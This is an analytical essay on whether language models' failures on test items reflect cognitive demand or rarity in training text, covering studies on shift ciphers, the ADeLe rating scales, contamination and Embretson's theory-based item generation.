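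Their results for time units show another difficulty in interpreting such gaps. When GPT-J converted decades to years with two worked examples, it solved 76.5% of items, and its accuracy was 38.8 points higher on common items than on rare ones. With eight examples it solved 99.6%, and the gap disappeared. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model could generalize because the task only requires adding a zero. But a model that solves nearly every item can't show a large gap, whatever the reason for its success. When GPT-J converted minutes to seconds, its accuracy rose from 25.5% with two examples to 58.4% with sixteen, but the gap grew from 62.5 to 82.7 points because the extra examples helped more with common items than with rare ones.

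The best way to establish that frequency causes success is to change the training text. Razeghi and colleagues cite two experiments of this kind, by Kassner and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, in which frequency helped determine whether a model memorized a fact or a rule about verb forms. These experiments provide stronger evidence than a correlation, but they concern memorized material, so they don't establish how much frequency affects a calculation with many steps.

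The number counts also bear on contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test items, or close copies of them, in training. OpenAI checked its earlier model GPT-3 for this by looking for test items that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. It also found few exact phrases of the form "NUM1 plus NUM2" in that text, and argued that the model's success at arithmetic was probably not due to memorization. Razeghi and colleagues reply that such checks are insufficient, because the frequency of a single number predicts accuracy. A benchmark with no copied items can therefore still favor models that have seen its numbers, names or question types more often.

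Rewriting items without making them more demanding can show whether a model relies on familiar wording. SVAMP, released in 2021, applies this method to elementary word problems. According to Zhou and colleagues, it showed that early systems' success on standard templates had overstated their ability. SVAMP's reasoning levels are only about 1, so heavy reasoning demands can't explain the systems' failures on it.

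### Common and rare versions of the same task

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of tasks, one common and one rare, that follow almost the same procedure. One pair used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The prompt stated the number of places and gave an example. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on five such pairs.

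| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 39% | Translate into an invented variant | 13% |

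The shift cipher is the best evidence that demand alone does not explain difficulty. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large sample of web text, and below 3% on all the others. Those others include a shift of 2, which requires slightly less counting than a shift of 3. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and writers on ciphers often repeat his example. The arithmetic pair has a similar explanation, because multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

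Some of the other pairs may also differ in demand. Finding the second letter of a word could be harder than finding the first, although GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so it had access to their letters. Sorting in reverse could also be harder in itself, which McCoy and colleagues checked with numbers. In their sample of web text, "alphabetical order" occurs about 150 times as often as "reverse alphabetical order", whereas "descending order" occurs about 1.5 times as often as "ascending order". GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order is not hard for it in general. Reversing the alphabet could still be a special case, as it is for people, who seldom practice it.

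*Embers of Autoregression* tested the effect of the answer's probability with three sets of sentences: sentences from a news site, the same sentences with some words replaced by less probable ones of the same length, and the second set with its words shuffled. GPT-4's accuracy at decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places ranged from 51% for probable sentences to 13% for improbable ones. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, its accuracy fell from 97% for probable answers to 53% for improbable ones. The input's probability had less effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with the same cipher, it scored 21% on probable sentences and 11% on improbable ones.

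These results show that frequency can make a large difference, but not how much of the difficulty of ordinary benchmarks it explains. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that put models in improbable situations because they needed the models to make mistakes. A doctor's question or a physics exam may contain nothing as unusual as a shift of 2.

Frequency can also be used to explain results after the fact. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web sample, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents, with more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts. Razeghi and colleagues likewise say that they may have counted the wrong thing for the items on decades and years. Both suggestions are reasonable, but a theorist who chooses what to count after seeing the results can explain almost any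 failure by rarity. To avoid this, researchers would have to name the text collection and the quantity they will count before testing the model, just as a demand theorist has to set the ratings beforehand.

### When people and models find different items hard

McCoy and colleagues argue from their results that tests designed for people can miss weaknesses that people don't have. Someone who can decode one shift cipher by counting letters could decode any other, so a test designer would see little reason to include several. McCoy and colleagues also discuss a study by Wu and colleagues that found similar weaknesses when the rules of a task were changed. For instance, models did worse at running Python programs when told to count positions in a list from 1, rather than from 0 as Python normally does.

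This affects the ADeLe scales because their levels refer to the share of people who can solve an item, so shifts of 2 and 3 should have the same level on every scale except perhaps atypicality. But GPT-4's odds of success were about 155 times as high for a shift of 3, a difference of five logits. A model whose success falls by one logit per level would show the same difference between level 0 and level 5.

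Zhou and colleagues accept that models can solve very hard college mathematics yet struggle with some basic arithmetic. Such reversals are not common in their battery, because success falls on nearly every scale as demand levels rise. Human-based levels are therefore a useful guide to which items in these benchmarks are hard for models. This result doesn't show whether the levels would work as well on items that are easy for people but rare in text, because the benchmarks contain few of them.

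### Evidence from newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered these items without first writing out their steps. McCoy and colleagues expected step-by-step prompting to raise accuracy. They claimed only that rare versions are harder than common ones, not that models can't solve them. A model trained to reason in steps might write down each letter of a cipher and its replacement. If this makes the model nearly certain of each letter, Bayes' rule implies that the whole sentence's probability should matter less. The rare version could still be harder if the model chose the wrong procedure or made more mistakes carrying it out.

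The ADeLe results offer only a hint that rarity matters less for models that reason in steps. When Zhou and colleagues predicted success on new benchmarks from the three extraneous ratings alone, the AUROC was 0.74 for GPT-4o but between 0.57 and 0.62 for the six reasoning models. However, only one of the three ratings concerns rarity, and the full demand profile also predicts the reasoning models' success less well.

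Open training data makes it easier to see how frequency effects begin. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) includes an experiment on OLMo-2 1B, a small language model whose training text is published. The model had to compare two things, such as the areas of two countries or the birth years of two people. A simple heuristic is to choose the name mentioned more often. This often works for areas, because large countries get more attention, but it would fail for a small country that is often in the news.

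The experiment trained the model from scratch and tested it every 200 steps up to step 1,000. In seven of the nine comparisons, frequency was the main influence on the model's choices at every test. In the other two, the results seemed to point to knowledge of the actual values, but the paper attributes this to noise because the model does badly on these comparisons even at the end of training. These steps come very early in training, so the finished model might not rely on the same heuristic. Still, the experiment shows that a model can pick up a frequency heuristic before it learns the facts needed to answer a question.

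### Separating the two effects

An experimenter can measure both effects by varying demand and frequency independently. Imagine a set of unit conversions in which every question states the conversion rates it needs. Low-demand items require one conversion and high-demand items require five. Half of the items use hours, minutes and seconds, while the other half use invented units with the same rates between them. Suppose a model's success rates are as follows:

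| | Common units | Invented units | Cost of rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversion | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| Five conversions | 70% | 47% | 23 points |
| Cost of extra steps | 26 points | 43 points | |

Both accounts are partly right here. If only demand mattered, the two columns would be equal, and if only frequency mattered, the two rows would be equal. The extra steps lower scores by 26 points with common units and 43 with invented ones, and invented units lower scores by 6 points in short items and 23 in long ones.

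Rarity lowers success rates by more percentage points in demanding items because the same change in logits produces a smaller change in percentage points near 100%. In logits, the invented units lower success by about 1.0 in both rows, and the extra steps lower it by about 2.3 in both columns. The linear logistic test model would therefore fit these results with one weight for steps and another for rarity. If rarity lowered success by 1.0 logit in the short items and 3.0 in the long ones, steps and rarity would interact, and adding their separate effects would not be enough.

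If a benchmark contained only the short items with common units and the long items with invented ones, the success rate would fall from 96% on the short items to 47% on the long ones, a drop of about 3.3 logits. No analysis of these results could divide the drop between steps and rarity. An evaluator who had rated only the steps would attribute the whole drop to them, although they account for about 70% of it. Real benchmarks are less extreme, but the comparison of GSM8K with USAMO 2025 has the same weakness.

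Invented units make content rare without requiring a search of the training text, but they can add other demands, because keeping track of unfamiliar words may take more attention or comprehension. The experimenter could ask raters to compare the two versions on every demand scale except atypicality, and discard pairs whose levels differ. Real names and numbers would reduce this problem, but the experimenter would need a model with open training text to count how often they appear.

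### Why the atypicality scale is weak evidence

ADeLe includes a rating for rarity, called atypicality, but GPT-4o estimates it without using counts from training data. The rating may therefore not be a sound basis for comparing the effect of rarity with the effects of the other demands. The estimates are consistent, though. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate them again, the two sets of atypicality ratings had an agreement of 0.93. Consistent estimates can still be wrong, and nobody compared these with counts from a training collection.

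GPT-4o and human raters disagreed about the atypicality of one item, which shows how uncertain these estimates can be. The item asks where Lotte Reiniger, a German pioneer of animated film, lived from 1980 to 1981. The human raters gave it level 3, and GPT-4o gave it level 5. Under the rubric, tasks found in standard benchmarks should be rated below level 5, and this question comes from one. GPT-4o also answered it correctly, even though the answer is not in the accompanying passage. It may have seen the answer in training more often than its rating implies.

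The scale also mixes rarity with demand. The rubric's examples put 2 + 2 at level 0, the sum of a five-digit and a four-digit number at level 2, and the sum of a 16-digit and a 17-digit number at level 3. Longer sums are rarer, but they also take longer and usually involve more carrying. A rater who follows these examples will give higher atypicality ratings to items that also demand more calculation. Zhou and colleagues report high correlations between atypicality and the other demands. Some of this correlation comes from the benchmarks, but some may come from how the rubric defines rarity.

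Because of these correlations, the predictions from demand profiles can't show whether items are hard because of their cognitive demands or because they are rare in training data. When Zhou and colleagues ranked the 19 ratings by their importance to the predictions, atypicality came tenth. That could mean that rarity has only a modest effect, or that the other ratings contain much of the same information. Even a first-place ranking would have been ambiguous, because atypicality may partly measure demand.

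A single rating also combines kinds of frequency that McCoy and colleagues treated separately, because the rubric covers both the type of task and the particular item. Decoding text shifted by 13 letters is a fairly common task, but nearly every sentence someone encodes is new. A question about a small town's second mayor has a common form, but its answer is a rare fact. The rating also leaves out how probable the correct answer is as text, although changing that alone raised GPT-4's decoding accuracy from 13% to 51%.

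Finally, each item has the same atypicality rating for every model, even though models are trained on different texts. A question that was new to a model in 2024 may occur many times in the training text of a model from 2026, because people have since published and discussed the benchmark. The atypicality rating would then be out of date, even though the item's demand for reasoning had not changed.

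A better test would be to run a model with open training text on the ADeLe battery and count how often each item's names, numbers and key phrases occur in that text. An evaluator could then fit an equation that predicts success from the demand levels and the logarithms of these counts. If demand levels predict failure only because demanding items are rare, the weights on those levels should fall to nearly zero once the counts are included. If the weights hardly change, rarity of the kind counted cannot explain the effect of demand. None of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues profiled has fully public training text, so this test would require another model.

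### How far the accounts are compatible

Knowledge demands may partly measure how often facts appear in text. The levels depend on how few people know something, and people seldom write about facts that few of them know. A model's ability on a knowledge scale could then roughly measure how often a fact has to occur in training before the model can recall it. In that case, explaining an item's difficulty by the rare knowledge it requires would be nearly the same as explaining it by how rarely that knowledge appears in text.

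For some facts, frequency in text would still differ from the share of people who know them. Millions of web pages repeat the standard wording of a software license, but few people can recite it. Most people know how a door handle feels on a frosty morning, though few write about it. If a model recited the license easily but did badly on questions about the handle, its performance would depend on frequency in text, not on how many people know the answer. The knowledge scales would then give inaccurate difficulty estimates for both items, even if they worked well for medicine and law.

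Reasoning demands are easier to separate from the frequency of particular items. There are about 8 × 10³¹ ordered pairs of 16-digit numbers, so no training collection could contain more than a tiny fraction of their sums. A model that adds such numbers reliably must be using a procedure. Razeghi and colleagues recommend that nobody claim a model can reason until it has done equally well on common and rare terms. This usefully guards against mistaking recall for calculation, but it is too strict as a test of whether a model reasons at all, because a student who makes fewer mistakes with familiar numbers may still be working out every answer.

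Frequency can also affect how well a model learns a procedure, while demand determines how many times the model has to apply it. Suppose a coded sentence has 40 letters and the model decodes each independently. To get 50% of sentences right, about GPT-4's accuracy for the common shift of 13, it has to decode 98.3% of letters correctly. To get 2% right, its accuracy for the rare shift of 2, it has to decode 90.7% correctly. A fairly small difference in accuracy per letter would become a large difference per sentence. If this explanation is right, the gap between the two ciphers should be smaller for shorter messages. With five letters, the model should get 92% of messages right with the common shift and 61% with the rare one.

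GPT-4's mistakes suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. When given a sentence in a rare cipher whose solution was "But this time, there may also be another reason", it wrote "Say what you, think and then be silent", which has almost nothing in common with the solution. In cases like this, the model seems to have stopped following the decoding procedure and produced a plausible English sentence instead. An experiment with shorter messages would need to count these replacements separately from single wrong letters, because only the single-letter errors should become less frequent when there are fewer letters to decode.

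## Testing a theory of difficulty by generating items to order

An experimenter would have to write new items to separate demand from rarity with unit conversions, because ordinary benchmarks don't contain five-step conversions between invented units. New items can also separate any two demands that tend to occur together in existing benchmarks.

When two demands correlate at r, an analyst needs about 1/(1 − r²) times as many items to estimate each demand's separate effect as when the demands are uncorrelated. Two pairs of ADeLe scales correlate above 0.8, so separating the effects within either pair takes at least 2.8 times as many items. At a correlation of 0.95, it would take about ten times as many.

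Features that nobody has rated can bias the analysis, however many items it includes. Someone who sets out to write a hard logic question may also choose an unusual topic and more tempting wrong answers. If the raters have no scale for tempting wrong answers, the analyst will attribute their effect to logic. An analyst who builds items to order can use the same mix of topics and wrong answers at every level of logical demand. They can also publish the predicted difficulty before the items exist, which shows that they did not fit the theory to the results.

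### Embretson's matrix items

In a matrix item, the test-taker sees a grid of figures with one missing and picks the figure that completes the pattern. Embretson, in *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, points out that in existing matrix tests, how an item displays its shapes, such as whether they overlap, correlates with the number of rules behind the pattern. A failure could therefore come from difficulty seeing the shapes or difficulty finding the rules. In work published in 1998, she built new items and controlled these features.

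She began with the theory of Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), who distinguished five relations between the figures in a matrix. The table lists them from simplest to most complex.

| Level | Relation | What the solver has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity | A feature stays the same along a row |
| 2 | Pairwise progression | A feature changes in steps, such as a shape that gets bigger |
| 3 | Figure addition or subtraction | Two figures combine to make the third, or one is taken away from another |
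| 4 | Distribution of three | Three shapes each appear once in every row |
| 5 | Distribution of two | Two figures in a row share a feature that the other lacks |

According to the theory, people try these relations one at a time, in this order. Someone who finds a distribution of three has already tried the three simpler relations, and must remember any rules found earlier in the same item. Carpenter, Just and Shell called this record-keeping "goal management". Solvers also have to work out which parts of the figures belong together. This is hardest for a distribution of two, because one figure has no matching part. The evidence for the theory came from eye-tracking, experiments and a computer program that simulated solving.

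Embretson quantified the theory with memory load, the sum of the levels of an item's relations. In one item, an X gets wider in one direction and bolder in the other, and three outer shapes each appear once per row and column. This item has two progressions (level 2 each) and a distribution of three (level 4), so its memory load is 8. Replacing the distribution of three with another progression would reduce the load to 6. Yang and Embretson estimated that each unit of memory load adds 0.20 logits of difficulty, so this change should make the item 0.4 logits easier.

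The simulation took verbal descriptions of the figures as input, so the theory did not cover how people perceive the shapes. Embretson added three features to address this: whether shapes overlap, whether overlapping shapes lose their separate borders (fusion), and whether a shape is distorted.

Embretson then wrote 30 structures, each specifying an item's relations and display, and made five items from each by changing the shapes. She reports that the theory predicted the difficulty of these 150 items nearly as well as it had for items in Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. It also predicted response times.

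She reports that two versions of the model explain 79% and 81% of the variance in difficulty on Raven's test. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 61.2% that Yang and Embretson give for the 150 new items. She may have mistakenly reported correlations of 0.79 and 0.81 as shares of variance. If so, the theory did almost as well on the new items, where the correlation is 0.78, as on the test it was developed for.

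However, Yang and Embretson's regression estimated the weight of each feature from responses to the new items. This tested whether the theory had identified the right features, but not whether it could predict how much each would matter. A stricter test would have applied the weights from Raven's test to the new items unchanged.

The new items also revealed a mistake in the theory. Figure addition did not fit the order in the table because it could be either very easy or very hard to recognize. A developer who always counted it as level 3 would mispredict the difficulty of some items.

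### Radicals and incidentals

The psychologist Sidney Irvine named the two kinds of features that item builders vary radicals and incidentals. Radicals are meant to change an item's difficulty, and incidentals are meant to leave it the same. The terms became known through *Item Generation for Test Development*, a 2002 volume he edited with Patrick Kyllonen, who later co-authored the ADeLe paper. In Embretson's items, the relations are radicals, and the choice between a triangle and a diamond is an incidental.

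Gierl, Zhou and Alves (2008) give an example from school mathematics in *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering*. Ann paid $1,525 for a square lawn at $45 per square meter, and the student has to find the length of a side (5.8 meters). Changing the price Ann paid is meant to be incidental. Making the lawn circular and asking for its radius is a radical change, because the student has to use a different area formula.

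The claim that a feature is incidental is a hypothesis. For example, changing the price Ann paid to $1,620 would have made the item easier, because the area would be exactly 36 square meters and the side exactly 6 meters, which a student could find without a calculator.

Embretson tested her own incidentals with 90 matrix items, three from each structure. She compared several statistical models of the answers, from one that treated all the items as equally difficult to one that gave each item its own difficulty and discrimination. Her log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each model makes the observed answers, imply that a model with one difficulty and one discrimination per structure achieved 88% of the improvement in fit from the simplest model to the most detailed. Changing the shapes within a structure therefore made little difference, as she had intended.

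A model that calculated difficulty and discrimination from the theory's features achieved only 48%. Most of what the theory missed was therefore in the structures themselves. The theory did not explain why two structures with the same number of rules and the same ratings on the other features could still differ in difficulty.

This model gives a formula for the difficulty of an untried item:

b = −2.142 + 0.715 × rules + 0.784 × abstract − 0.748 × fusion − 0.373 × distortion

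The last three features are 1 if present and 0 if absent. An item with three rules and none of the other features has a difficulty of 0.00. Adding a fourth rule raises this to 0.72, while adding abstractness instead raises it to 0.79. A developer who wants an item of about this difficulty can therefore choose which process makes it hard.

The negative weights are a problem for the theory, because Embretson included fusion and distortion as features that make figures harder to take in. Yang and Embretson's regression on all 150 items gave distortion a positive weight of 0.51, with borderline statistical significance. Display was the same for all items within a structure, so these weights may reflect something else about the few structures with fused or distorted shapes. Diehl and Embretson later avoided this problem by making 64 items that combined each of eight structures with eight kinds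 of display. Display did affect difficulty, but its effect was small compared with that of the rules.

Changing incidental features may leave difficulty the same in one test but alter it in another. Embretson describes a study of the GRE by Bejar and colleagues in which items cloned from the same quantitative question were about equally hard. People's scores on the cloned items correlated with their regular GRE scores as highly as two regular GRE scores correlate with each other. But *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)* (2024) found that clones of matrix items were not always equivalent and warned against treating them as exchangeable.

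Cloning a good item is an example of what Gierl and colleagues call generation from weak theory. This method can supply thousands of items, but the developer knows only that they should be about as hard as the original. Generation from strong theory starts with an account of how people solve the items, so the developer can predict and control difficulty. Gierl and colleagues found few strong theories in 2008, mostly for narrow tasks such as mental rotation.

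Test publishers have a practical reason to want theories of item difficulty. According to Embretson, 30 to 50% of handwritten items typically fail their tryouts. *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation* (2025) notes that developers with a cognitive theory can predict how items will perform without expensive field tests. Embretson wanted a computer to generate each item during the test, at the difficulty most informative about the test-taker. Studies suggested that using predicted difficulties would reduce precision only slightly, and that a few more items would make up for this.

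### Tests of AI systems that vary complexity

Zhou and colleagues built ADeLe by applying their rubrics to existing benchmarks, so its items have the correlated demands that Embretson's method is designed to avoid. In reviewing earlier work, they found only a few language-model benchmarks designed around numerical levels of demand. Other researchers have changed items less systematically. Zhu and colleagues paraphrased problems or added context and answer options, which Zhou and colleagues compare to raising the demands for verbal comprehension and attention. Cao and colleagues wrote new questions for each level of Bloom's taxonomy.

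Zhou and colleagues object that these methods require running each model on many new prompts, whereas their own method can calculate an ability profile from existing results. This saves a lot of work for anyone who evaluates models routinely. But existing results cannot replace new items for testing the theory, and a few hundred would be enough for a useful test.

Puzzles are the easiest items to generate at different levels of complexity. In a logic-grid puzzle, for example, the solver uses clues to work out the color, pet and drink that belong to each house in a row. Three houses with three attributes have (3!)³ = 216 possible arrangements, while six houses with six attributes have about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. ZebraLogic, a benchmark released in 2025, contains such puzzles in many sizes, and language models' accuracy falls steeply as the puzzles grow.

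But a larger puzzle has more clues to read and more intermediate results to remember, and it usually requires harder deductions. Volume, attention and logic therefore rise together, as they do in existing benchmarks. Volume alone could explain part of the fall in accuracy, as it could in the Tower of Hanoi.

A puzzle generator could isolate logic by keeping the number of houses and clues the same. In the easier puzzles, each clue would settle something directly. In the harder ones, the solver would have to assume a value and follow the consequences until they led to a contradiction.

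Generated puzzles can also be impossible to solve, which was part of the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*. In one of its puzzles, River Crossing, pairs made up of a person and their protector must cross a river, and no one may be left with another pair's protector while their own is absent. A boat that holds three can get five pairs across, but not six. Critics objected that the study had counted failures on impossible versions of the puzzle against the models.

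Critics also argued that the full solution to a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle could be longer than a model was allowed to write. Suppose a model can write 64,000 tokens and uses ten for each move. The 4,095 moves for twelve discs take about 41,000 tokens, but the 8,191 moves for thirteen discs take about 82,000, so a failure with thirteen discs would not be evidence of poor reasoning.

Neither objection explains every failure. The moves for ten discs take only about 10,000 tokens, so a model that fails there reached the output limit only if it used the remaining tokens to work out the solution. Failures on River Crossing puzzles with five or fewer pairs also need another explanation. Before running any model, the builder of such a test should have a program solve every puzzle and check that the answer fits within the limit.

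A language model can write verbal items. *Automated Generation of Verbal Analogical Reasoning Items*, a conference paper from April 2026, combines this with Embretson's approach. A cognitive model identifies the features that affect each stage of solving an analogy, and GPT-4o then helps put those features into items. But the builder should not rely on the language model's own estimates of difficulty, because *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found that even a recent model tended to underestimate it.

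### A test of the logical reasoning scale

An evaluator could use generated items to test the ADeLe scale for logical reasoning. Suppose a model has an ability of 3.5 on this scale and its curve has a slope of 1. On new items that require level 3 logic and little else, it should succeed 1/(1 + exp(3 − 3.5)) = 62% of the time. On items that require level 5 logic, it should succeed 18% of the time. The evaluator has to use the model's actual slope and fix it before the test. With a slope of 0.5, the predictions would be 56% and 32%, so someone who could choose the slope afterwards could make many different results appear to match the predictions.

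Zhou and colleagues give an example of a question that may be at level 4. It asks how A relates to E when every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D and every D is an E. The correct answer is that nothing follows. In an easier version, every A could be a B, every B a C, every C a D and every D an E, so every A is an E. The two versions are about equally long and use the same kinds of words, so they differ mainly in the logic they require. The evaluator would also need some hard items with a definite conclusion, because otherwise a model could do well on the hard items by always answering that nothing follows.

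The scale is supposed to be general, so the test should include several kinds of items. The evaluator could use category statements, seating arrangements, rules for an invented game, and contracts that define all their terms. Ten templates of each kind, with five variants per template, would provide 200 items at each level. The model should solve about 124 items at level 3 and about 36 at level 5.

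A system is likely to succeed or fail on variants of the same template together. If results within a template correlate at 0.2, the 200 items provide about as much information as 111 independent ones. In 95% of such tests, the success rate should then fall between 53% and 71% at level 3, and between 11% and 25% at level 5. About 20 independent items per level would be enough to show that level 5 is harder than level 3, but the larger number lets the evaluator check whether it is harder by the predicted amount.

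Before any model attempts the items, independent raters should rate each item's demands without knowing which level the writer intended. The raters could be several people and a language model from a different company than the model that wrote the items. The evaluator would keep an item only if most raters put its logic at the intended level and all its other demands at level 2 or below. If the raters rejected most of the items intended for level 5, that would already be a problem for the rubric, because it would suggest that a competent writer cannot use it to write items at that level.

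The table shows how the evaluator could interpret some possible results.

| Success at level 3 | Success at level 5 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 18% | The prediction was correct |
| 40% | 40% | The logic rating has no bearing on how hard these items are for the model |
| 62% | 45% | Logic makes items harder, but by much less than the scale implies |
| 82% | 38% | The difference between levels is right, but the model's ability on these items is 4.5 instead of 3.5 |

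A few rating errors could not reconcile the theory with a success rate of 45% at level 5. If 15% of those items belonged at level 4, the expected success rate would rise only from 18% to 21%. Even if all of them belonged at level 4, it would be 38%.

A result of 82% and 38% would be harder to interpret. The evaluator calculated the ability of 3.5 from a slice of the ADeLe battery in which level 5 items may also require level 5 knowledge or attention. The new items lack those extra demands, so the model might do better on them even if the scale is sound. The evaluator could instead estimate the model's ability from a separate batch of generated items and use the main batch only to test the predictions. But this would no longer test whether abilities measured on existing benchmarks carry over to new items, which most users of the profiles need to know.

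The average can also match the prediction while hiding large differences between kinds of item. If the model solved 2% of the level 5 seating puzzles and game questions but 34% of the level 5 contracts and category statements, its overall rate would be the predicted 18%. But level 5 would not mean the same difficulty in each kind of item, so the scale would not be general. With 50 items of each kind, a gap this large would be easy to detect. Such a gap would also help explain why the demand ratings predict o1's results much less well on new benchmarks.

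Testing other models would show whether the items measure logic in particular. A model with a logic ability of 5 should solve 88% of the level 3 items and 50% of the level 5 items. A model with a logic ability of 3.5, the same as the original model, but much greater knowledge should do no better than the original. If it did much better, the items would require something besides logic that large, knowledgeable models tend to have.

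### Where generated items can mislead

Some demands are hard to vary without changing others. Embretson could make a matrix test that required working memory but little abstraction by leaving out the abstract relations, and she expected its scores to correlate with fewer other measures. An item that requires level 5 metacognition but little knowledge or reasoning may be harder to write, because the solver needs something difficult to monitor. The scale for conceptualization, learning and abstraction may also be hard to separate from logic. If several skilled writers tried and failed to produce items high on one scale and low on the other, the two would be redundant by Zhou and colleagues' criterion.

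Templates and language models also tend to produce familiar kinds of items. In the example above, a chain of "all A are B" statements is a textbook pattern, whereas the harder version is an unusual combination. Part of the difference in success could come from how often each pattern appears in training data. Invented words do not solve this, because the pattern stays familiar. The evaluator could include easy items with rare patterns and hard items with common ones, such as well-known types of puzzle with new details, and check that the level of logic affects success equally for rare and common patterns.

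A model may do well on one generator's items by learning patterns in the templates, without getting better at logic. Sanghi and Dowe's program similarly got close to an average human IQ score by recognizing a few types of problem. Embretson saw new items as protection against test-takers who have already seen the old ones. This works less well if a developer has the generator and can train a model on a million items from the same templates. The model might then solve 95% of the level 5 items while hardly improving on other logic problems. Keeping the templates secret would help for a while. A more reliable check is to have another team write new templates at the same levels and see whether the model does as well on those.

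The test would also be too easy for many current models. A model with a logic ability of 8 should solve 95% of the level 5 items, and one with an ability of 10 should solve 99%, so the results would barely distinguish them. The evaluator would need items at levels 7 or 8, which the rubrics do not yet describe separately. Only about 3 people in 10 million should be able to solve a level 7 item, so it would be hard to find raters who could confirm its level.
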